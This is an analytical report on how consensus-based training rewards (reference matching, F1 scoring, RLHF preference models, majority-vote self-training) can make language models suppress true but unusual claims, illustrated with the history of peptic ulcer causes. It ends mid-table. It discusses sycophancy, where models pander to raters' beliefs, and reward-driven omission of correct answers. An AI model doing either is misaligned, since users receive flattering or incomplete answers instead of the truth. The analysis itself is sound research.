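# Do Consensus-Based Rewards Teach Models to Suppress True but Unusual Information?

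## Rewards that measure agreement, and what is in dispute

A consensus-based reward is a training score for a language model that rises when the model's answer agrees with one somebody wrote in advance, with the judgement of a group of raters, or with the majority of the model's own attempts. Developers rely on such scores because they rarely have a direct measure of truth, and an answer key or a panel of raters is usually a decent substitute. But a correct answer may earn nothing, or less than a more familiar one, if it is missing from the answer key or the raters do not believe it. Whether this teaches models to withhold true but unusual information is an open question, partly because it combines several claims that need different evidence.

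### How a reward changes a model

A language model does not hold a single answer to a question. It assigns probabilities to many possible answers and draws one each time somebody asks. Reinforcement learning changes those probabilities. The model generates several answers to a prompt, a grader scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters so that higher-scoring answers become more likely. The grader can be a person, a text-matching rule, a model that imitates raters, or another language model acting as judge. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, reduces the update to one line:

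Δθ ∝ Ψ · ∇ log π(y | x)

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and the gradient term is the direction to move the parameters θ to make y more likely. Ψ is a score for how good y was. Training makes y more likely when Ψ is positive and less likely when it is negative.

Ψ often measures how good an answer is compared with the others in its batch. In Group Relative Policy Optimization, a common algorithm for training reasoning models, Ψ is the answer's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a model gives eight answers to one question, and the grader gives six of them a reward of 1 and the other two a reward of 0. The average is 0.75, so Ψ is about +0.58 for each of the six and about −1.73 for each of the two. Training then makes the two lower-scoring answers less likely, whether or not they are true. If all eight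 receive the same reward, every difference from the average is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

Developers usually add a brake. They keep a frozen copy of the starting model and charge the trained model for drifting away from it:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The second term is the KL penalty, which uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the new distribution of answers has moved from the old one. The coefficient β sets the penalty's weight. The larger β is, the closer the model stays to its original distribution, even when moving away would increase its reward. The penalty does little to protect rare answers, because dropping an answer the model seldom gave adds little to the divergence.

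### A question about ulcers

We can illustrate the problem with the question of what causes most peptic ulcers, which are sores in the lining of the stomach or duodenum (the first part of the intestine). Expert opinion on this changed within living memory, so we can say roughly what graders would have marked correct at different dates.

A hypothetical model, graded by people from the early 1980s, answers that a bacterium causes peptic ulcers. The Nobel Assembly (2005) describes stress and lifestyle as the accepted major causes in 1982, and *Knowledge About Causes of Peptic Ulcer Disease* (1997), a report from the CDC, the US public health agency, adds excess acid.

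The model is right. In 1982 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, two doctors in Perth, completed a study of 100 patients. They found the organism now called *Helicobacter pylori* in every patient with a duodenal ulcer and in 80% of those with a gastric ulcer. *The 2005 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine* (Van Der Weyden, Armstrong and Gregory, 2005) recounts that the Gastroenterological Society of Australia did not accept an abstract of the findings for its annual conference. The editor of *The Lancet* wanted to publish the full paper but had trouble finding reviewers who agreed that it was important. The paper appeared in June 1984.

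Those graders had reasons beyond stubbornness to doubt a bacterial cause. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) shows that by the middle of the twentieth century many researchers thought ulcers had several causes, and that treatments aimed at acid appeared to work. Bacterial theories also had a poor record. Early in the century, two researchers each blamed a different microbe, and later work could not reproduce either result. A grader in 1940 would have been right to mark down those two answers.

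Doctors accepted that bacteria cause ulcers before most of the public did. In surveys from 1994 and 1996, about 90% of primary-care physicians and gastroenterologists named *H. pylori* as the primary cause. In the CDC survey of early 1997, about 60% of American adults agreed that too much stress caused ulcers, and only 27% agreed that a bacterial infection did. A panel of doctors at that time would probably have accepted the true answer, while a panel drawn from the public would probably have rejected it.

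Suppose the reference answer in a present-day question set, written in advance for comparison, is only "H. pylori". The model replies that *H. pylori* causes ulcers and that aspirin and anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen do too. This is also right. *Peptic Ulcer Disease* (2024), a review in *JAMA*, reports that about 42% of patients have the infection and that these drugs are a factor in about 36%. There was a hint of this in the Perth study, where the bacterium was rare in patients whose ulcers were linked to such drugs.

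The reference answer is also weaker in light of the newer figures. In 2005 the Nobel Assembly still attributed more than 90% of duodenal ulcers and up to 80% of gastric ulcers to the bacterium. At 42%, infection alone no longer accounts for "most" ulcers, so the longer answer is better. Stress also remains a minor cause. *Peptic ulcer disease* (2024), a review in *The Lancet*, includes ulcers that arise from the stress of critical illness.

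The bacterium answer contradicts a false belief that its graders hold. The painkiller answer only goes beyond the reference, which can happen even if no one involved believes anything false.

### Four ways to reward agreement

The simplest consensus-based reward checks whether the model's final answer matches the reference:

r(y) = 1 if answer(y) = reference, otherwise 0

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic graders, describes this kind of check and its counterpart for computer code as the basis of most open reasoning models. The check takes little compute and needs no human rater, but a rule that compares strings of characters may reject "0.5" where the reference reads "1/2". On the ulcer question, a strict rule gives the painkiller answer 0. A lenient rule that searches for "H. pylori" anywhere in the text gives it 1, the same score as the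 bare answer. The extra true information doesn't raise the score under either rule.

For captions, summaries and translations, where no two people write the same sentence, developers have instead rewarded similarity to one or several references:

r(y) = (1/m) · Σⱼ sim(y, referenceⱼ)

The function sim typically counts shared words and phrases, and the formula averages it over m references, so an answer can now earn partial credit. But the words about painkillers match nothing in a reference that reads "H. pylori", and a measure that penalises unmatched words will lower the score for including them. Collecting more references helps only if at least one of them mentions painkillers.

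Many tasks have no reference at all, and there developers turn to raters. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains to score well on that prediction. The second model is the reward model. It is usually a language model itself, altered so that it produces one number for each answer. The standard way to fit it is the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns a difference in scores into a probability of preference:

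P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The fitted score r(x, y) becomes the reward. If four out of five raters prefer "stress" to "a bacterium", the best-fitting gap between the two scores is ln 4, or about 1.4, in favour of stress. If they split evenly, the gap is zero. The score therefore tracks how many raters would choose an answer, and a rater who knows the subject counts as much as one who is guessing.

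The choice of raters therefore matters a good deal. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) point out that common misconceptions can affect the labels, and that hiring more raters does not help when different raters make the same mistake. They also note that OpenAI had described selecting raters for agreement with its own researchers' judgements, which adds a second layer of consensus to the data.

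The remaining form needs neither raters nor references. The model answers the same question many times, and the most frequent answer serves as the key:

r(y) = 1 if answer(y) = the most frequent answer among the model's N samples, otherwise 0

This majority-vote reward can work well without an answer key. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) drew 64 answers per problem for the vote and raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 12.9% to 40.2%. A gain that large strongly suggests that the majority is often right, at least in mathematics. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the same model's accuracy fell slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%. In the ulcer example, the outcome depends on which answer the model already tends to give. A model that answers "stress" in five samples out of eight will drift towards stress. Regardless of what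 doctors thought in 1982, a model trained on modern medical texts will probably drift towards the bacterium.

Developers often combine these forms. According to Lambert, the final stage of training for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, mixed automatically checked reasoning problems with reward models for general preferences.

### Three claims inside one question

A false negative is a correct output that the grader marks wrong, and a false positive is a wrong output that the grader marks correct. The graders of the early 1980s make both errors on the ulcer question, because they reject the bacterium and accept stress as the cause. The strict matching rule makes only a false negative when it rejects the painkiller answer. The 1980s graders therefore push the model towards a false answer, while the matching rule pushes it towards a true answer that is shorter and less complete.

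The claim that agreement rewards teach models to suppress unusual truths combines three separate claims. The first is that graders give true but unusual statements lower scores than they deserve. The second is that a model trained on those scores makes such statements less often than it otherwise would, which is what "suppression" means here. The third is that the model acquires a general habit of saying what its graders believe, even on subjects that never came up in training.

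The grading claim can hold while the training claim fails. If the model already answers "a bacterium" in all eight of its samples and the grader rejects all eight, the scores are identical and the group comparison gives the model no reason to change. Scattered mistakes can also be fairly harmless. Gupta and Joshi write ρ⁻ for the rate of false negatives and ρ⁺ for the rate of false positives. A correct answer then earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a wrong one earns ρ⁺, so the gap between them is

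J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

A grader that rejects 30% of correct answers at random and accepts 10% of wrong ones is still 60 percentage points more likely to accept a correct answer than a wrong one, so training goes in the right direction, but more slowly. In one experiment that the survey covers, a model's score on a mathematics test rose from 4.82% to 72.02% even though the experimenters had flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.85% when the rewards were clean.

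That result is only partly reassuring here, because graders reject unusual claims based on what they say, not at random. If the model is choosing only between "stress" and "a bacterium", the graders of the early 1980s reject every correct answer and accept every wrong one. J is then −1, and training on that question pushes the model toward the wrong answer, even if the same graders do well on everything else.

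The training claim can hold without any general habit. Majority-vote training shows this most clearly, because correct answers can disappear even though there is no outside grader whose beliefs the model could learn. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked individual mathematics problems while a small model trained on its own votes. On the problems where the model got worse or never succeeded, the correct answer won the vote about 58% of the time early in training and almost never by the final third. Meanwhile, the model's overall test accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%.

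If 1980s graders had trained a model out of giving the bacterium answer, it would have to shade its answers on other subjects towards their views as well to show that it had learned a general habit. It might do so on diet and heart disease, for example, even though nobody had ever scored it on that subject. The nearest familiar behaviour is sycophancy, the tendency of models to pander to the views of the person they are addressing. Casper and colleagues reported in 2023 that RLHF could amplify sycophancy in some cases, but that sycophancy also appears in models before any such training and that it was still unclear how much of it RLHF causes.

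There are three positions on these claims. The first is that agreement rewards do suppress true minority claims, because any answer that scores below the alternatives loses probability whether or not it is true. The second is that they mainly filter out error, because most answers that depart from a consensus are wrong, and a model that drops them becomes more accurate overall. The third is that the problem comes from crude matching rules, thin references and poorly chosen raters, all of which developers can fix while still rewarding agreement.

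## The case that agreement rewards suppress true minority claims

According to the strongest version of the suppression argument, rewarding agreement makes true minority claims rarer even without careless raters or faulty training. Every rater could give an honest opinion, the reward could reproduce those opinions exactly, and the optimiser could find the best solution available. The model would still state these claims less often, because the score measures agreement and few raters agree with a minority claim.

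A similar problem arises when people are paid to agree. In *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, Waggoner and Chen (2014) studied schemes that ask several people the same question and pay them according to how closely their answers match. They showed that these schemes draw out common knowledge (roughly, what everybody knows that everybody else knows) and not necessarily the truth. A doctor who had seen the Perth results in 1983, and whose pay depended on matching a colleague, would have done best to write "stress". Waggoner and Chen also showed that when answers can't be verified, no payment scheme can do much better unless we restrict what the participants might know. A model in training doesn't reason about its rewards as a person might, but rewarding it for agreement favours the same answer.

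A true claim can lose under an agreement-based score in three ways. It is penalised if including it lowers the score, unrewarded if including it leaves the score unchanged, and outvoted if more raters prefer a competing answer to the one that contains it. These cases rest on different assumptions, and the argument is much stronger for some than for others.

### Penalised claims

Suppose that a grader splits an answer into separate claims and compares them with the claims in a reference. Precision is the share of the answer's claims that also appear in the reference. Recall is the share of the reference's claims that also appear in the answer. The F1 score combines the two:

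F1 = 2 × matches / (claims in the answer + claims in the reference)

Now suppose that an annotator picked at random writes the reference. Annotators include claim A with probability 0.9, claim B with probability 0.6 and claim C with probability 0.1. Claim C is true, but most annotators have never heard of it. The average reference therefore contains 1.6 claims. If we treat the score as a ratio of expected values, the possible answers do as follows:

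| Answer | Expected matches | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1.8 / 2.6 = 0.69 |
| A and B | 1.5 | 3.0 / 3.6 = 0.83 |
| A, B and C | 1.6 | 3.2 / 4.6 = 0.70 |

Adding C raises the expected number of matches by only 0.1 but makes the answer one claim longer. A model that maximises this score will drop C, even though no annotator has said anything false or objected to C.

The ratio of expected values is an approximation that works best over a large batch of questions. For a single question, we can instead average the F1 score over every possible reference. If the three claims appear independently, the scores are 0.70, 0.80 and 0.67, so C still loses.

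The general rule takes one line of algebra. Write the current score as N/D. Adding a claim that matches with probability p changes it to (N + 2p)/(D + 1), which is higher only if 2p is greater than N/D. At the best attainable score F*, this becomes:

include a claim only if p > F*/2

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved this rule for programs that attach labels to documents. It also applies to claims if we treat each possible claim as a label. *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) derives the same threshold differently, by setting the derivative of the score to zero. In our example the threshold is half of 0.83, or about 0.42, so B is included and C is left out. Since F1 can't exceed 1, the threshold can't exceed 0.5, and a claim that more than half of the annotators would write is always worth including.

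The rule does not depend on whether a claim is true. The probability p is only the chance that an annotator wrote the claim down, so the rule treats a true claim and a false one the same if each appears in a tenth of references.

The probability a claim needs to be included also depends on the other candidate claims. Lipton and colleagues give the example of an item with a probability of 0.1. It belongs in the best output if nothing else in the batch is more probable. But if there are many other items, each with a probability of 0.5, the best attainable score is close to 2/3 and the item would need a probability above 1/3. An unusual claim therefore has a better chance of inclusion on subjects where annotators agree about very little than on those where they largely agree on what belongs in an answer.

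Another of their results limits the argument. If a program can't tell likely labels from unlikely ones, it maximises F1 by predicting all of them. In a case study on tagging medical articles from a vocabulary of 26,853 terms, they show that a program with no useful information about the rare terms should predict them often, at least when the score averages F1 over terms. So a model will drop C only once it has learned that C is the kind of claim annotators leave out. This assumes less than the argument that models learn to simulate their graders, since the model only needs to learn which kinds of claim tend to score.

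The three probabilities are close to what patients actually believed about ulcers. According to a CDC timeline, consumer research in 1995 found that nearly 90% of people with ulcers blamed stress or worry and 60% blamed diet, while nearly 90% did not know that *H. pylori* causes ulcers. If a patient chosen at random had written the reference, the best-scoring answer would have been "stress and diet", and adding the bacterium would have cost about 0.14 points. (Believing in a cause is not quite the same as writing it down, so this is only a rough fit.)

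The general public was somewhat better informed. According to the CDC, 72% were unaware of the link in 1995, so at most 28% could have written it into a reference. With the figures for stress and diet unchanged, adding the bacterium still lowers the score from 0.79 to 0.74. The bacterium claim would have passed easily with primary-care doctors, most of whom had accepted it by then.

The painkiller answer has the same problem today. If the reference answer is only "H. pylori", then "H. pylori" gets an F1 of 1, while "H. pylori and painkillers" gets 2/3.

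An agreement reward therefore penalises a true but unusual claim only if the score deducts for unmatched claims, annotators tend to leave out the same true things, and the model can drop the claim without damaging the rest of its answer. The last condition usually holds for lists of causes, but it may not hold in a mathematical proof, where removing a step can break the argument.

### Unpaid claims

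Recall alone has no such deduction. If the reference contains only A and B, an answer with both has a recall of 1 whether or not it also includes C. In the one reference in ten that does mention C, including it raises the score. Averaged over annotators, adding C raises recall from 0.94 to 1.00 in our example, so recall slightly favors keeping it.

C risks being left out only when something else limits the answer. If there is room for only two claims, the best choice is to omit C, because A and B together have an expected recall of 0.94, compared with 0.63 for A and C. A length penalty has a similar effect. B adds 0.375 points of recall and C about 0.06, so any penalty per claim between those two figures removes C but keeps B. A developer might add such a penalty just to stop the model from rambling.

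Some rewards called F1 behave more like recall in this respect. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, train a reward model that writes a critique of two responses before choosing between them. A second model lists the key points that a good critique should cover and marks each one as matched, missing or misstated. With m, u and e as the three counts, the critique earns

q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

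If a critique matches three of the four key points on the list and omits the fourth, q is 6/7, or about 0.86. If it misstates the fourth, q is 0.75. A correct observation that isn't on the list doesn't change q. Li and colleagues also reward the model for choosing the right response, and an unlisted observation could still help with that. But the model that writes the lists is first trained on human critiques, so its lists may well omit points that human critics seldom raise.

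For the ulcer question, an answer that names H. pylori has a recall of 1 against the reference "H. pylori", whether or not it also mentions painkillers. A model with enough room can therefore mention both causes without lowering its score. If the prompt asks for a single cause, the model will probably leave out painkillers, but that omission is due as much to the instruction as to the reward.

### Outvoted claims

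In RLHF, raters vote on whole answers and not on separate claims. We can work out exactly what training does with their choices if we assume that it finds the best solution to the objective with the KL penalty. For a single prompt, the problem is to

maximise Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)), subject to Σ π(y) = 1

where π_ref is the starting model. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) goes through the standard derivation. We attach a multiplier λ to the constraint and set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

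r(y) − β (ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for π(y), and collecting everything that does not depend on y into a constant Z, gives

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y) / β) / Z

Training thus multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β) and then rescales the results so that they sum to one. When we compare two answers, Z cancels, and only the gap between their rewards matters. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, if a share p of raters prefers the conventional answer, the gap is ln(p / (1 − p)). The odds of the conventional answer against the unusual one are therefore

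final odds = starting odds × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derive an equivalent formula and report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. The exponent is then between 10 and 100. If the starting model is equally likely to give either answer, the final odds in favour of the conventional one are:

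| Raters preferring the conventional answer | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 1.04 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 55 to 1 |
| 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 58 to 1 | about 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1 |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | about 1 million to 1 | about 10⁶⁰ to 1 |

In the middle row, 60% of raters prefer the conventional answer. If β is 0.1, even starting odds become 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1. The model then gives the unusual answer less than 2% of the time, although 40% of raters preferred it.

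Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme form of this "preference collapse", where a model virtually disregards minority preferences. Without a KL penalty, a 51% majority is enough for the model to always give the majority's answer. Adding the penalty reduces this effect but does not eliminate it. With the penalty's weight, β, at 0.1 and more than 70% of raters preferring one answer, that answer gets over 99% of the probability. Xiao, Li and colleagues argue that this happens even if the reward model represents human preferences perfectly, so better data collection would not remove it.

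*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) traces the problem to an earlier step, when developers average different groups' preferences into a single objective. Its evidence comes from a controlled setting with constructed preference data, so it gives little indication of how large the effect is in commercial models. The two accounts are compatible, because averaging determines which side has the majority and optimisation then exaggerates that majority. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the same sequence.

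The starting model's probabilities also matter. Xiao and colleagues emphasize them most, because an answer that starts with almost no probability tends to stay improbable whatever the raters think. They sampled pairs of responses from two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and found that the starting model very often gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability. The reward model's preferences were spread more evenly. They suspect that length explains much of this, since each additional word makes a particular response less probable. That weakens the finding as evidence about claims, because a model can word the same claim in thousands of ways, and each wording may be very improbable even if the claim itself is common.

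Comparisons also don't record how much better one option is than another. Casper and colleagues imagine one option that raters always value at 1, and another that they value at 10 in the 40% of cases where they notice its worth and at 0 otherwise. The second option averages 4 but loses 60% of the comparisons. A true but unusual claim could easily be in this position, since it may be very useful to the minority of raters who recognise it and look like a mistake to everyone else.

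Slocum and colleagues offer a similar example from mathematics. If 60% of preferred solutions to geometry problems use classical constructions and 40% use coordinates, the trained model may try constructions nearly every time. On a problem that only coordinates can solve, it would fail repeatedly, even though it had the right method before training.

In the ulcer example, if a model begins undecided between "stress" and "a bacterium" and the panel favours "stress" by 60 to 40, training at a β of 0.1 moves the model to odds of 58 to 1 for stress. Having already learned the truth would give a model some protection. If it started at 58 to 1 for the bacterium, the same training would bring it to even odds. At a β of 0.01, no realistic starting confidence would be enough.

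A panel of doctors from the mid-1990s would have produced the opposite result. If nine in ten of them preferred the bacterium, the formula would multiply its odds by about 3.5 billion, because it amplifies the majority view whether or not that view is correct.

These numbers depend on several assumptions. The two answers must be mutually exclusive, so that the model cannot mention both. Raters must judge by what they already believe. They need not have a typicality bias, a preference for familiar text among equally correct answers, though one would tilt the vote further. The reward gaps must also equal the true log-odds of the raters' preferences. Xiao and colleagues concede that this often fails, because reward models tend to overfit their training comparisons. In that case β may partly correct an exaggerated reward, and they expect its distorting effect to be fairly minor. The odds of 58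 to 1 are best read as the optimum of the training objective, not as a forecast for any particular model.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, under a KL penalty, every answer that starts with some probability keeps some at the end, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. This is correct in the sense that the model never rules such an answer out completely, but the answer can still become too rare for users to see. If it comes up once in a million responses, even a user who asks a thousand times is unlikely to see it.

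### Rare answers that score just as well

If a rare true answer earns the same reward as a common answer, exp(r/β) in the same formula is equal for both, so training should leave their relative odds unchanged. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) makes this point and adds that lowering β does not improve the rarer answer's odds against the common one. The paper describes the loss of variety as the correct solution to the stated objective, so a better optimiser would only reach it more reliably.

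Suppose a lenient rule gives full marks to both "H. pylori" and "H. pylori and painkillers", and the model starts out giving the short answer 19 times as often as the long one. In theory, the ratio is the same after training. The long answer may even become more common overall, because both answers gain probability as the wrong ones lose it. This would not count as suppression under the definition used here.

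Actual training can be less kind. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed an idealised training run that maximises average reward with no penalty. For two answers i and j, they found that

rate of change of ln(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

where p is an answer's current probability and a is its reward minus the current average. Say the short answer has a probability of 0.5, the long one 0.1, and wrong answers the remaining 0.4. The right answers earn 1 and the wrong ones 0, so the average is 0.6 and a is 0.4 for both right answers. The short answer's term is 0.20 and the long answer's only 0.04. The short answer pulls ahead simply because the model gives it more often.

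Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse onto a few answers is unavoidable under this objective. The drift may be slow, though, because *a* shrinks towards zero as the model stops giving wrong answers. A KL penalty counteracts the drift, but they argue that it needs careful tuning to prevent collapse. They tested the idea on a grid with four equally rewarded regions. A model trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization put most of its probability on one region, despite an added incentive to explore. When they divided each reward by the frequency of its outcome, the model covered all four.

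The formula also assumes that a model can represent any set of probabilities. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined very simple models, in which each symbol depends only on the one before it, with β set to 0.02. Across eight random starting points, the trained models produced valid outputs 99.6% of the time, but the variety of those outputs fell close to zero. The same kind of model could have come much closer to the intended spread of outputs, but one such alternative was valid only 43% of the time. If large language models face the same trade-off, developers will have a good reason to accept some loss of variety, including the loss of rare correct answers.

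### Matching the vote instead of magnifying it

Xiao and colleagues asked what penalty would make the model's answers mirror its raters, so that a 60 to 40 preference produces a 60 to 40 mix. By solving a differential equation they found essentially one candidate, apart from terms that make no difference to the solution. They call the method preference matching regularisation, and it replaces the KL penalty with the negative logarithm of the answer's own probability:

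maximise E[r(x, y) − ln π(y | x)]

On average, the added term equals the entropy of the model's answers, a standard measure of variety. The best solution is now π*(y) = exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(y′)). For two answers, this equals the Bradley–Terry probability, so the model gives the answer favored by a 40% minority 40% of the time.

The formula no longer includes the starting model, which had kept the text fluent. When Xiao and colleagues applied the method directly to OPT-1.3B, its perplexity rose above 2,300, compared with about 7 for standard RLHF. (Perplexity measures how improbable text is word by word, and very high values usually mean gibberish.) They then applied the new penalty only to responses that were already reasonably probable under the starting model, and kept a KL-style penalty for the rest. This version produced readable text and reduced the mismatch between the model and its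 reward model from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B.

This compromise is especially awkward for unusual claims. The protected group excludes responses to which the starting model assigns low probability, and rare truths are more likely than common ones to appear in those responses.

More fundamentally, the method reproduces people's opinions whether or not they are correct. Xiao and colleagues say they want matching only for prompts that have no single correct answer and depend on personal preference. Applied to our ulcer panel, the method would produce a model that blames stress 60% of the time and a bacterium 40% of the time. This is better than blaming stress 98% of the time, but not much use to a patient who asks once. Casper and colleagues note that a model that is 90% sure of "yes" should say "probably" every time, instead of saying "yes" nine times and "no"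 once. Similarly, the most helpful reply in 1984 might have named the accepted causes and then mentioned the new evidence for a bacterium. Whether a panel would have preferred that reply is a separate question from how the optimiser treats the panel's votes.

Slocum and colleagues propose a related method with an adjustable setting that ranges from standard RLHF to proportional representation. Intermediate settings gave the best results. They suggest noise in the ratings as one possible reason for the weaker results near full proportionality. Raters in their dataset disagreed 37% of the time, and much of that may have been random error. If so, magnifying the majority corrects some of the errors, as taking a vote would. The votes alone don't show whether the 40% who chose the unusual answer knew something the others didn't or had made a mistake.

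## The case that agreement filters out error, and that its faults can be repaired

The formulas behind the suppression argument imply that consensus rewards also make false minority claims rarer, and models produce many of those. One reply to the argument is therefore that penalizing unusual claims mostly does good. Another accepts that graders reject correct answers but attributes this to crude matching rules and answer keys that are too short, which developers can fix while still rewarding agreement.

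### Most departures are errors

Suppose a model disagrees with its graders on 1,000 questions and is right on 5% of them. Penalising every disagreement would remove 950 errors and 50 correct answers, a ratio of 19 to 1 that most people would accept. If the model were instead right on 60% of them, the same penalty would remove 400 errors and 600 correct answers. The case for filtering therefore depends on how often the model is right when it disagrees with its graders.

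That share depends on how accurate the model is relative to its graders. Take yes-or-no questions, and assume that the model and the grader make their mistakes independently. They disagree only when exactly one of them is right, so

odds that the model is right when they disagree = model's odds of being right / grader's odds of being right

A grader who is right 95% of the time has odds of 19 to 1. Against that grader, models of different accuracy do as follows:

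| Model's accuracy | Share of departures that are right | Errors removed per truth lost |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 19 |
| 80% | 17% | 4.75 |
| 95% | 50% | 1 |
| 96.6% | 60% | 0.67 |

The argument is very strong while models are well behind their graders, but it reverses soon after they catch up. Even a model that is behind its graders on average can be ahead of them on particular subjects, where the filter would do harm.

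The break-even point is 50% only if a stated falsehood and an omitted truth do equal harm. If the falsehood does ten times as much harm, penalising departures from consensus does more good than harm as long as fewer than about 91% of them are right. That weighting may be reasonable for a chatbot that advises patients. The reverse weighting seems more sensible for a model meant to help researchers find new causes of disease, and it lowers the break-even point to about 9%.

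*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) measures this share for mathematics answers that a 7-billion-parameter model produced and an automatic check marked wrong. On re-examination, 16.4% were correct, so there were about five errors for each correct answer. The check was mostly removing errors, though at a much lower ratio than 19 to 1. A stronger model would probably have made fewer real errors, and correct answers would then have made up more of those rejected.

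Correct and incorrect answers that differ from the consensus both receive no reward, so the reward does not help the model distinguish them. The model might still learn to tell them apart on its own and become more accurate than the labels it was trained on, which researchers call weak-to-strong generalization.

### What a vote adds

The usual reason for trusting a panel over a single rater goes back to the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, Condorcet's theorem covers questions with two possible answers. If voters err independently and each has the same chance of being right, above one half, then the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, approaching certainty.

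Eleven independent raters who are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority about 75% of the time. With 101 such raters, the figure is about 98%. But if each rater is right only 40% of the time, the figure falls to about 25% for eleven raters and about 2% for 101.

To see why, imagine adding two raters to a panel with an odd number of members. They can change the result only if the panel was split by a single vote. Suppose the last rater cast that vote, and that each rater is right with probability p. The new raters then correct a wrong majority with probability (1 − p)p² and overturn a right one with probability p(1 − p)². At p = 0.6 these are 0.144 and 0.096, so the larger panel does better. At p = 0.4 the two values are reversed, so it does worse.

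The argument that agreement filters out error is weakest in assuming that raters err independently. Raters who never speak to each other may still have read the same textbooks, and shared evidence or concepts will lead them to the same mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dilemma in repairing this assumption. We can restore independence by looking only at cases where the shared influences are the same, but some of those cases will be misleading, and in them each voter is more likely to be wrong than right.

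Suppose raters are right 70% of the time on four-fifths of questions and 20% of the time on the remaining fifth, which are misleading. Their overall accuracy is 60%. A panel of eleven, deciding by majority vote, gets about 92% of the ordinary questions right and about 1% of the misleading ones, for a total of about 74%. A larger panel can never do better than 80%. On the misleading questions, a single rater gives the true answer one time in five, but voting almost eliminates it. The cause of ulcers was a misleading question in the early 1980s, because the available evidence suggested acid and stress.

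Panels of language models have the same problem, and researchers have measured it. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026)) is too long a name for its result, which fits into one formula: k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes.

At the measured correlation of 0.391, the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.18 independent votes, and adding more judges of the same kind could never raise that number above 2.6. All nine were wrong together on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected in the whole set. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) notes that correlated errors and shared biases can even reverse the majority's advantage.

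A majority-vote reward is unusual because samples from a given model on a given question are independent. Drawing more of them therefore only makes it more certain which answer the model is most likely to give, whether or not that answer is true.

### Random mistakes mostly slow learning

Even a good panel or matching rule will make mistakes, but training can absorb a surprising number of them if they are random. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed this using J, the gap of 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻ between the average rewards of correct and wrong answers. Let p be the share of wrong answers in a large batch. Correct answers earn 1 − ρ⁻ on average and wrong ones earn J less, so the average reward across the batch is 1 − ρ⁻ − pJ. Subtracting that average from each group's reward leaves

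correct answers: +pJ

wrong answers: −(1 − p)J

With a perfect grader, J is 1 and these become p and −(1 − p). Random errors therefore multiply both by J. As long as J is positive, correct answers still gain probability and wrong ones still lose it.

Group Relative Policy Optimization also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, so the gap between correct and wrong answers becomes J/σ. If half the answers are wrong, a perfect grader produces a gap of 2. A grader that rejects 30% of correct answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones (J = 0.6) produces a gap of about 1.2.

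Rad and colleagues summarise this as "rate, not fate": noise changes how fast a model learns but not where it ends up, unless J falls to zero or below. They tested the idea by training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs and flipping the verdicts on individual programs at random. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of the test problems at the first attempt. After two passes through the training data, the results were:

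| J | Correct programs rejected | Wrong programs accepted | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 10% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.16% |

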